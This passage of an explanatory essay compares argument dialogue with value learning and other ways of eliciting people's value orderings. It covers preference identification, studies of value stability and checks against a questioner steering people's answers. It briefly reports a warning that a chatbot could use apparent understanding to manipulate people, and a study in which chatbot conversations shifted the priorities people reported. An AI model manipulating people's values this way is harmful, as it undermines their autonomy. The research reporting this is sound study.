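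Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 write the questions. Each of 388 people spent five minutes using one of six methods. In three, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for the person to judge. In the other three, people judged existing news articles, chosen at random or for their variety, or wrote a short description of their preferences. The topics were which articles a person would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, which is much like the question about Hal and the insulin.

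The model then predicted each person's answers to new cases. Its own questions often led to better predictions than descriptions or labelled examples. People also found that answering the questions took less effort, and the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. With only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, small differences between the methods are uncertain. In preliminary tests that used language models in place of people, Li and colleagues also found no significant difference between three ways of selecting existing examples. Careful selection may therefore help less in practice than the arithmetic suggests.

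The table compares these methods with argument dialogue.

| Method | Input | Assumption about the person | Output | Number of questions | Treatment of error | Reasons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | choices between two options | usually chooses the option with the higher score | scores or weights | many, but a group can share them | errors are likelier when scores are close | none |
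| Inverse reinforcement learning | observed actions | acts to get what they want, apart from errors of a known kind | reward function or weights | none, but many observations | usually random slips | none |
| Active queries | replies to selected examples | depends on the model being fitted | scores, weights or predictions | fewer, if selection works | can form part of the calculation | only if the system asks |
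| Open questions from a language model | free text | can describe their own preferences | a transcript and predictions based on it | a few minutes of conversation | usually no explicit model | whatever the person mentions |
| Argument dialogue | accepted arguments and declared preferences | accepts arguments by the rules of the VAF | a value ordering, often partial | at least 7 to rank five values with yes-or-no replies | the questioner must add an error rate | arguments and preferences used in defence |

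### A little privacy for a lot of safety

Weights and orderings can lead to different conclusions about the same person. In an invented example, a town asks a resident about two proposals and scores their effects out of ten:

| Proposal | Safety gained | Privacy lost | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera at a dangerous junction | 8 | 1 | accepts |
| Tracking everyone's phones | 2 | 6 | rejects |

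Let w be the weight the resident gives safety, and 1 − w the weight she gives privacy. She accepts a proposal if the weighted gain in safety exceeds the weighted loss of privacy. Accepting the camera means 8w > 1 − w, so w is more than 0.11. Rejecting phone tracking means 2w < 6(1 − w), so w is less than 0.75. Any weight between these limits is consistent with both replies. With w = 0.5, the camera scores 3.5 and phone tracking −2. If doing nothing scores 0, the Bradley-Terry model gives her a 97% chance of accepting the camera and a 12% chance of accepting phone tracking.

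In a VAF, each proposal has a supporting argument that promotes safety, and a privacy argument attacks that supporting argument. Nothing attacks the privacy arguments. The resident can accept the argument for the camera only if she ranks safety above privacy, because otherwise the attack succeeds. She can reject the argument for phone tracking only if she does not rank safety above privacy. No value ordering, complete or partial, allows both replies, so FIND AUDIENCE reports failure.

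The resident's two replies are reasonable, so a questioner who blamed the conflict between them on careless answers would make things worse. If both replies had the same error rate, they would cancel out, and the questioner would know no more about her values than at the start.

### Repairing the value ordering

One fix is to split a value by degree. If the VAF distinguishes serious losses of privacy from minor ones, the resident can rank avoiding serious losses above safety, and safety above avoiding minor losses. Splitting safety instead also works, since the resident can then rank large gains in safety above privacy, and privacy above small gains.

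To tell these two orderings apart, the town needs a proposal with a large effect on both values. Suppose it considers face recognition on every street, which would gain 8 points of safety and lose 6 of privacy. The resident rejects it if serious losses of privacy rank above safety, and accepts it if large gains in safety rank above privacy. Her answer is also useful for estimating weights, because she accepts if w is more than 0.43, the middle of the range still possible.

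Splitting values into degrees makes a dialogue much longer. Five values with three degrees each give 15 values to rank. Even if a larger gain or loss always ranks above a smaller one of the same kind, 168,168,000 orderings remain, and identifying one takes at least 28 yes-or-no replies, compared with 7 for the original five values. Someone also has to decide where a minor loss becomes a serious one.

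However, a split ordering can represent some people whom a weighted sum cannot. Suppose somebody accepts any minor loss of privacy for any gain in safety, but refuses a serious loss however large the gain. They accept a proposal that gains 1 point of safety and loses 3 of privacy, and refuse one that gains 10 and loses 4. The first reply requires w to be more than 0.75 and the second requires it to be less than 0.29, so no single weight fits both. People who think of privacy as a right may well reason like this.

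The questioner could instead let the resident's ordering vary by context, with safety above privacy on the roads but below it for her phone. This suits the approach of Bench-Capon and colleagues, who say that the values used in a debate are particular to that debate. But a separate ordering for every proposal would fit any replies and predict nothing. To justify a context, the questioner should ask about several proposals within it and check that one ordering explains all her replies.

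The resident may also think that phone tracking would make almost no difference to safety. Her reply would then dispute the facts, and she could still rank safety above privacy. The questioner can check this by asking whether she would accept tracking if it didn't reduce her privacy. If she would, the small gain in safety matters to her, and this explanation is wrong.

Argumentation methods can also use numbers, as Bodanza and Freidin do in their numerical version of a VAF. With the scores above and equal importance for the two values, the argument for the camera withstands the attack on it, but the argument for phone tracking doesn't. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) concerns the related task of turning a user's preferences into arguments' initial numerical scores. These approaches keep the arguments, but they need the same scales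 as value learning.

### The identification problem

Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do may not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The same behaviour could come from:

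- a person who wants nothing in particular and just happens to act this way;
- a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they did;
- a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite and always picks the worst way to get it.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. All three explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, while a realistic one is probably more complicated because it has to describe how people's biases work. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any realistic explanation in which someone wants R can also be reversed into an equally simple one in which they want the opposite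 of R and plan in the opposite way.

This ambiguity is worse than the usual ones in inverse reinforcement learning. Some of those are harmless, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what a person should do, and observing the person in more situations can resolve many others. Similarly, when several value orderings fit one accepted set, another argument may separate them. But the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They add that whatever a system then does, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best result, is at least half the worst possible.

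They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share such assumptions already, since they often agree when judging each other's motives and mistakes.

Argument dialogue faces the same problem, because the rule for accepting arguments acts as a planner. Suppose that someone reverses the VAF's rule, so that an attack fails if the target's value ranks below the attacker's. If they rank property above life, they will accept exactly the same arguments as someone who follows the original rule and ranks life above property, so no list of accepted arguments can distinguish the two. An observer who infers that life ranks higher is relying on the VAF's rule, which is a normative assumption. The assumption is sensible, but the experiments with students show that people don't always judge arguments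 as the rule predicts.

### How far reasons help

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a full house and would lose only if Bob held the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, judging from the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, judging from his confidence, that he does have them. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand but lead to the same action.

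The obvious next step is to ask Alice why she called, but her answer is good evidence only if she has no motive to hide the truth. If she says she thought she had the better hand, this supports the first explanation. She would say the same thing if she wanted to flatter Bob, at least in front of him.

Stated reasons are better evidence of people's values when people have little to hide. Someone who installs solar panels may care about the environment, saving money, both or neither. Liscio and colleagues, who cite the same identification problem, use this example to explain why they collect written motivations as well as choices. Reasons also count against the perverse reading of a VAF. A person who says that Hal can take the insulin because life matters more than property has contradicted that reading, unless they also use "matters more" to mean the opposite.

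Choices and reasons together are stronger evidence of values than either alone, but using both adds the assumption that the reasons people give for a choice reflect the values behind it. Liscio and colleagues relied on this assumption in the Dutch energy survey. They acknowledge that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks moral choices come from intuition rather than deliberation, but reply that they aim to support public participation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions.

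That answer is adequate for a consultation, where it is fair to take people at their word, but less so for a system that will act on someone's behalf. If the person decided by intuition and thought of a reason afterwards, the system may learn how they justify their choices instead of what they will choose next. It should check the reasons against the person's other choices, including some they did not have to explain.

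### Learning from many people's choices

The strongest argument for value learning is its scale. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between train routes, without having to explain them. Each route had a travel time, price, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains).

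The researchers assumed three values: comfort, saving time and saving money. They treated a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In 28% of cases, each route was better on only one of these, so the system determined which was more comfortable.

Nine choices are few for estimating one person's weights, so the system sorted people into groups with similar choices and estimated one set of weights for each group. With three groups, the results were:

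| Approximate number of people | Weight for time | Weight for money | Weight for comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

Overall, the weights reproduced 84.5% of people's choices, compared with 80.7% when everyone shared a single set of weights. The system did not use people's reasons for travelling, but those reasons fit the groups well. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the group that cared most about money, twice their share of the sample, although that 16% is only about six people.

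The large weight for comfort is less convincing. With a single set of weights, comfort received 0.99 and the other values almost nothing. The researchers suspect that the system exploited the 28% of cases in which it could set the meaning of comfort itself. If so, "comfort" partly describes whatever people chose, and the same doubt applies to the largest group. The number of groups was also a judgement. The system always used as many groups as it was allowed, and the researchers chose three because two hardly improved on one, although their quality measure favoured two.

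*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same approach to a society, with one shared understanding of each value and different priorities for different groups. Argument dialogue has no comparable way to pool replies from different people. A questioner could start with the orderings common in a person's group, but all the dialogues described above build each person's ordering from scratch.

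### Values in conversation

Researchers have also begun to look for people's values in ordinary conversation. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month. On average, each wrote about 159 messages covering 110 topics. A language model then predicted how each person would answer a standard questionnaire on the 19 Schwartz values. In a two-hour interview, participants also examined a graph of topics from their chats, the evidence behind it, and replies the model had written on their behalf.

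The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well. The model tended to overestimate how much people cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is stronger evidence that the system was persuasive than that it was accurate, and Yun and colleagues warn that a chatbot could use apparent understanding to manipulate people. Participants objected when the model overinterpreted passing remarks, missed cultural nuances or relied on stereotypes.

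A month of chat gives a system far more material than a short dialogue, but it may not include a choice between two values. Someone may talk about their family every day without ever having to choose between family and work. *Values in the Wild* (2025) uses a language model to list the values in real conversations, without ranking them. Its prompt limits the list to values that people actively express, and excludes requests for information and text they are only editing for someone else. This avoids some false inferences, but two people with the same list could have opposite priorities.

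An interviewer can steer the conversation towards what is still unknown. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), a language model acting as an interviewer judges whether each response provides valuable information about a person's views. It is prompted to ignore whether it agrees with those views and to treat repeated information as less valuable. Such a model can assess a response to any question, whereas a questioner in an argumentation dialogue can count the value orderings that a reply rules out, but only for arguments in the framework.

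Conversation can also clarify what someone means by a value. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes a system that asks about both particular examples and general features, and encourages people to reflect on their answers. Two house buyers who both value fun could then explain that one means restaurants and the other means the countryside. All of these systems may influence the answers they collect, since in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) a brief conversation with a chatbot temporarily shifted the value priorities people reported.

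### Reasons that a person can challenge

The strongest case for argument dialogue is that people can dispute what it infers about them. Suppose the train system tells a traveller that comfort has a weight of 0.92 in her choices. She may feel that this is wrong but have nothing specific to answer. In an argument dialogue, the questioner could say that she accepted the argument for the direct train despite the argument that it costs more, so she seems to rank comfort above money. She might reply that she had a heavy suitcase that day, that her employer paid, or that she only wanted to be sure of arriving on time. Each reply corrects a different step in the inference. If her employer paid, the objection about cost did not apply to her, and her choice shows nothing about how she values money.

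Yun and colleagues' participants could also challenge the model's inferences because they could see the evidence for them. A language model can therefore offer some of the same benefits by keeping a transcript and quoting from it. A VAF adds an explicit rule for deriving a ranking from replies, so the person can see which reply mattered and what would follow from a different one. The rule also exposes conflicts. No ranking in the VAF fitted the resident's replies about both the camera and phone tracking, which gave the questioner a reason to ask what distinguished the two proposals. The weights fitted both replies, so a system that relied on them would have had no reason to ask.

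Contestability takes extra work, because someone has to write the arguments, decide which attacks which and label their values before the dialogue starts. The case law example needed 24 arguments for one narrow area of law, and software that labels values still makes many mistakes. The Swiss survey needed only four facts about each route. For a public decision about phone tracking, the extra work may be worthwhile, because residents will want to know why the town thinks they support tracking.

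## Whether the ordering is stable, and whether the dialogue changed it

The orderings a town infers by asking residents about phone tracking will help with later decisions about safety and privacy only if residents keep ranking the two values the same way. They may not, because people change their minds and because a dialogue can lead someone to declare a ranking they did not hold before.

### Two views of people's priorities

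Bench-Capon and colleagues build on Searle's claim that preferences typically come out of practical reasoning. They make the stronger claim that nobody can rank their aspirations outside a particular context.

Psychologists who use Shalom Schwartz's theory of values mostly take the opposite view, and many think that priorities settle by early adulthood and then change little. They allow for exceptions. According to *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), Schwartz names wars and other events that affect a whole society, physical decline with age, and personal events such as becoming a parent.

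Liscio and colleagues say that priorities can vary with the decision, but they also rely on Schwartz's claim that values are stable to explain why policymakers should learn what citizens value. A government that knows why people want solar panels can use that knowledge in later decisions.

The two views lead to different predictions:

| What the questioner does | Prediction if priorities depend on context | Prediction if priorities are stable |
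|---|---|---|
| Asks the same questions a month later | The same ranking if the person considers the same arguments again | The same ranking, apart from mistakes and slow change |
| Compares the same two values in another context | No reason to expect the same ranking | The same ranking |
| Presents the same arguments in a different order | Possibly a different ranking, because it forms along the way | The same ranking, apart from mistakes |

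Asking again in the same context can't settle the dispute, since both views allow for the same answer. The questioner also has to compare the values in a second context and allow for mistakes. Let d be the share of people who give different answers when the questioner asks twice in one context, and d′ the share whose answers differ between the two contexts. People who rank the values the same way in both contexts will give different answers with probability d, and people whose ranking really reverses will do so with probability 1 − d. If c is the share of people whose ranking reverses, then

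d′ = (1 − c)d + c(1 − d), so c = (d′ − d) / (1 − 2d).

If 10% of replies are wrong, d is 18%. If 35% of people then gave different answers in the two contexts, about 27% of all the people asked would really have opposite rankings. The formula assumes that mistakes are equally common in both contexts and for everyone, which is unlikely to be exactly true. By using it, the questioner still avoids treating every changed answer as a changed value.

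### Evidence from long-running surveys

Leijen and colleagues surveyed 1,599 people in the Netherlands, aged 16 to 84 at the start, seven times between 2008 and 2020. The researchers compared each person's ordering of nine values in 2008 with their ordering in 2020, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Generation | Mean correlation | Median correlation |
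|---|---|---|
| Silent Generation | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Baby Boomers | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Generation X | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Millennials | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Everyone | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Nine values make 36 pairs. A correlation of 0.70 typically means that about 8 of those pairs have switched order, and a correlation of 0.51 means that about 11 have. Most people therefore kept most of their ranking for 12 years, but a questioner who relied on a particular preference from 2008 had a fair chance of being wrong by 2020. The middle half of the sample had correlations between 0.47 and 0.84, and a few people had almost reversed their ranking.

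These figures partly reflect priorities that most people share. Benevolence was the most important value overall, and power was well below average in every generation. Two strangers would therefore rank values fairly similarly, so a correlation of 0.61 overstates how far people kept the priorities that distinguish them.

Measurement error has the opposite effect, making values look less stable than they are. Leijen and colleagues also checked, for each value, whether the people who cared about it more than others did still cared about it more in a later survey. The average correlation was 0.53 over both one year (2008 to 2009) and three years (2017 to 2020), and 0.44 over all 12 years. If people's values drifted steadily, the correlation should have been clearly lower after three years than after one. Most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is probably noise, because people whose values haven't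 changed still fill in the same survey differently on different days. If all of it is noise, the 12-year correlation without noise would be about 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83.

Other studies also report how far people keep their positions relative to one another. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. The average correlations were 0.69 between the first two surveys and 0.77 between the last two. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 adults for three years and describe their priorities as highly stable, except that conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) became less stable among women after 50.

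Stability of this kind does not guarantee that anyone's value ordering stays the same. If everybody comes to care more about security and less about stimulation by the same amount, each person keeps the same position relative to everyone else on both values, so both correlations are 1. But many people who used to rank stimulation above security now rank security higher.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that people's values kept changing, on average, until about age 40, which contradicts the usual view that they settle in early adulthood. Conservation and concern for others became more important with age, and achievement and power became less important. The paper used two German studies, one that followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, and one of 19,566 people from the general population that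 covered 26 years.

*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that the more important a value is to a person, the more stable it is, so a questioner has more reason to trust the top of someone's ordering than the bottom. The four longitudinal studies in *The Structure of Value Change* found that values that conflict in Schwartz's theory change in opposite directions, while compatible ones change together. If someone who once put stimulation above security now ranks them the other way round, and also cares more about conformity and tradition, the change is probably real. If no other values have moved, it is more likely to be a mistake.

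None of these surveys tested Bench-Capon and colleagues' claim. Vecchione and colleagues used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people rate how similar they are to briefly described imaginary characters, such as a woman who wants to be very successful and hopes that others will recognise her achievements. Researchers calculate an order from these ratings. Nobody has to give up security for stimulation, and the descriptions aren't tied to any decision. Someone could give the same ratings for 12 years and still rank the two values differently when choosing a job and when choosing a holiday.

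### Asking the same moral question again

Studies of kidney allocation come closer to a dialogue, because people have to choose between two patients with different needs and circumstances. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who answered at least 300 questions. Six of the 60 choices appeared twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients sometimes switching sides, to make the repeats harder to recognise.

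Three of the six choices were easy, and almost everyone agreed on them. In one of the three hard ones, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week, and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited 3 years, could work 40 hours, and was obese. The first patient was chosen 53% of the time.

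For each person and each repeated choice, Boerstler and colleagues measured how often the person picked the patient they picked most often. The average was above 99% or very close to it for the easy choices, and between 86% and 88% for the hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and four features, the averages for the hard choices were between 90% and 95%. (The paper's abstract puts the rate of changed answers to hard choices at 10–18%, which is somewhat higher than its tables do.)

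People were not answering at random. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on this measure, not 50%, because whichever side came up more often would count as the usual answer. Careless clicking is also an unlikely explanation, because a window asked people to confirm which patient would receive the kidney after each choice, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time.

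The closeness of the decision mattered most. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then calculated a score for each patient. The closer the two scores, the less consistent the person's answers (the correlation between the score gap and consistency was 0.43 for the hard choices). People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For the two patients described above, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they did so, compared with 9.1 seconds when they chose as usual.

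A complete value ordering does not predict this. Someone who put waiting time first and applied the ordering strictly would always choose the patient who had waited longer, and would find the choice easy. In all three hard choices, the patients differed on every feature, so the highest-ranked feature would have decided each one. But people wavered when the reasons were evenly balanced, which suggests that they were either weighing the features against each other or had not ranked them.

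Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and then checked how often two models predicted the same choice. To see how much disagreement the method itself produces, they invented a respondent who followed a fixed ordering exactly, giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then to whoever had more elderly dependents if the waiting times were equal, and so on down the list. In the larger study, the average agreement was:

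| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same invented respondent in different sessions | 88.6% |
| The same real person in different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different real people | 73.4% |

Even a respondent with a fixed ordering would therefore have seemed to change 11% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to reveal the ordering exactly. Real people seemed to change nine points more often than that, and those nine points are a better estimate of how much they varied. A person's model for one session predicted their choices in another session only slightly better than it might have predicted a stranger's. The comparison isn't exact, because the models for different people used answers from all their sessions.

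Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people, eight features and up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. The rates for the general public may be higher, since people who return for a third session are probably more careful than those who don't.

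Again, people were less consistent when the choice was close, when they considered more features and when they took longer to answer. The agreement between a person's models from two sessions fell slightly as the time between the sessions grew (correlation −0.12). As in the Dutch survey, most of the variation was already present after a short interval.

Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 people into four groups, according to whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median. The 147 people who were stable on both counts relied on few features from the start, and on fewer still by the end. The 153 who were unstable on both counts used many features in every session and kept changing how much each one mattered. These numbers don't show how many people changed their values, because splitting a group at the median always labels about half of its members unstable.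 Even so, an AI model trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. For three of the four training sessions tested, its error rate for the unstable group also rose over time.

It is unclear what a system should learn from people who come to rely on fewer features, because they may be tired or they may have worked out what matters to them. Their early answers are a better guide to what they value in the first case, and their later answers are in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

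Both kidney studies used hypothetical patients and lasted about two weeks at most. They measured choices between patients and did not ask anyone to accept an argument or rank values. Every repeated choice came on a different date and was presented differently, so the results combine the effects of time and order.

### Preferences that form during questioning

Asking people for their reasons can change their answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews in which people explained how they would allocate kidneys. Four changed their view of whether a feature was relevant while discussing it. Two changed their minds about whether having dependents should matter after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant.

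That last change would mislead a questioner who looked only at rankings. Someone who changes their mind about which value an argument about working hours promotes may give the argument more weight while ranking the values as before. The questioner could then wrongly conclude that they had moved economic productivity up their ordering.

Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research in which people formed their preferences while making choices, and suggest that people may start with complicated ways of deciding and simplify them with practice. This fits what Bench-Capon and colleagues say about rankings that emerge from a debate. But if the simpler ranking then remains stable, it also fits the view that settled priorities exist, provided we allow that some people have not reached them yet. A questioner should keep asking such people and give more weight to their later answers.

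A dialogue can also persuade someone to change a ranking. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that a chatbot shifted people's reported priorities only temporarily, so a ranking recorded immediately after a conversation may not last. Hadoux and Hunter's cycling chatbot is weaker evidence that dialogue changes rankings, because they measured only belief, and a person can come to believe that they should cycle without ranking health any higher.

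If the dialogue changes a person's value ordering, that is a problem when the goal is to infer the ordering, but not when the goal is to help the person form one. In both cases, the resulting ordering depends on which reasons the person heard.

### How a missing argument produces a commitment

Suppose a resident wants her town to close the high street to cars, and the questioner's framework contains three arguments:

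- x: close the street, because people would breathe cleaner air (health).
- y: leave it open, because shops would lose customers who drive (prosperity).
- z: shops would gain more customers on foot than they lost by car (prosperity).

Argument y attacks x, and z attacks y. Because y and z promote the same value, z defeats y however the resident ranks health and prosperity. Nothing attacks z, so she can defend x with z, a W1 reply, without declaring any preference.

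If the questioner leaves z out, the respondent's only defence of x is to declare that health ranks above prosperity. The rest of the game is unchanged, and the proof that a winning position is admissible still holds for the smaller framework. If she accepts both x and y, FIND AUDIENCE also returns health above prosperity, and nothing in the record shows that z would have given her another answer. The questioner would get a warning only if the respondent rejected y, because nothing left in the framework attacks y and FIND AUDIENCE would report failure.

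The declaration may be false. If the resident ranks prosperity first but knows that shops would gain customers, she has a good reason to support the closure. But if she can choose only from listed arguments and that reason isn't among them, she must either give up x or claim a ranking she doesn't hold. If she has never compared the two values, she may adopt the ranking on the spot because it lets her keep the proposal.

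A questioner who controls two such arguments can choose the direction of the ranking. Suppose the resident also wants the town to hold a night market, and the framework contains a second set of arguments:

- x′: hold the market, because it would bring in trade (prosperity).
- y′: don't hold it, because the noise would keep people awake (health).
- z′: the market would replace rowdy late-night drinking in the square, so people would sleep better (health).

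Here y′ attacks x′, and z′ attacks y′. The preference that she declares now depends entirely on which replies the questioner includes:

| Replies available | Proposals she can keep | Preference she must declare |
|---|---|---|
| z and z′ | both | none |
| z only | both | prosperity above health |
| z′ only | both | health above prosperity |
| neither | one | depends on which one she keeps |

In the first three cases she supports the same two proposals against the same two objections. In the last case she can't keep both, since defending them requires opposite preferences. If she answers each objection as it comes, a questioner who raises y first will record that she ranks health higher, and one who raises y′ first will record the opposite. The rules for withdrawing a commitment would let her take back an answer, but she would still have to choose between the proposals.

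The questioner may not intend any of this, since whoever writes the framework may not have thought of z. Some of Bodanza and Freidin's students, for example, raised objections that the researchers had left out of the insulin dilemma. Leaving an argument out is also not always wrong. If the town has good evidence that pedestrians wouldn't make up for the lost trade, z is false, and the resident does have to choose between cleaner air and the shops. The questioner could include z along with the evidence against it, so that the resident can see why it fails.

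### Checks for instability and steering

The questioner should raise each important comparison twice in the first session, with different arguments, and once more a couple of weeks later. Disagreement between answers within the session gives an estimate of the error rate, and any extra disagreement after two weeks points to real change. If 18% of people give different answers within a session and 25% do so after two weeks, the formula for comparing contexts implies that about 11% have really changed their ranking. But a survey of 100 people is too small to establish this, because a gap of seven percentage points could easily arise by chance. With 400 people, the change would be reasonably clear.

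If a choice is hard, one changed answer is weak evidence that someone has changed their mind. On the hardest choice in the kidney experiment, people departed from their usual answer 14% of the time. Someone who does this will give two different answers about 24% of the time when asked twice, even if their mind hasn't changed. If the questioner starts with a 10% estimate that a real change has occurred, a different answer should raise it to about 26%. For an easy choice, on which people depart from their usual answer 1% of the time, a different answer should raise it to about 85%. The questioner should therefore ask about hard choices a third and fourth time before concluding anything.

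The questioner should also vary the order of the objections. The kidney researchers shuffled the features and switched the patients, which stops any one order from biasing the average result but doesn't show how much order matters. A better test for a dialogue is to randomly split people into two groups and raise the objections in opposite orders. If 60% of one group end up ranking health above prosperity and only 40% of the other do, many of the rankings depend on the order. With a single person, the questioner can return later and start with the last objection.

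To find missing arguments, the questioner can start with the moves in which someone declared a preference, and ask whether that person knows of a reason, concerning the same value as the objection, to reject it. For the high street, the questioner could ask, "Leaving clean air aside, is it true that closing the street would be bad for the shops?" An answer such as z removes the need for the preference. It also helps if people on each side of the dispute read the framework beforehand and add anything they think is missing.

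Once the missing arguments have been added back, a program can repeat the test for required preferences. It has to check the whole position again, not just the one attack, because a new argument may have attackers of its own.

An experiment could show whether leaving out z changes people's values or only what they say. The researcher would show z to half of the participants, then ask everyone about a new proposal that sets health against prosperity and has no reply like z. If those who never saw z were more likely to put health first, the first dialogue would have changed how they rank the values. If the two groups gave the same answers, the declaration was probably only a move in the dialogue. Asking again two weeks later would show whether any difference lasted.

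Finally, the questioner can show people the ordering and ask whether they endorse it. The questioner should do this after the missing arguments are back, because people who have just declared a preference may stand by it to seem consistent. The questioner should state the ordering in ordinary words, show which reply it came from, and describe a new case where it would make a difference. "You seem to think that clean air matters more than the shops. Would you still think so if three of them had to close?" is a better question than "Do you rank health above prosperity?" The possible answers should include "It depends" and "I haven't decided".

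Some people will agree with almost anything a questioner says about them. To find out how common this is, the questioner can show a random half of the participants the reverse of their inferred ordering. If 80% endorse the inferred ordering and 70% endorse the reversed one, endorsement is very weak evidence that the inference is right. It would be much stronger evidence if only 15% endorsed the reversed ordering.

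A value ordering can be partial, so when a preference fails one of these checks, the questioner can leave that pair of values unranked rather than reverse the preference. The questioner can also note what the person said and when, and keep the preferences that passed.
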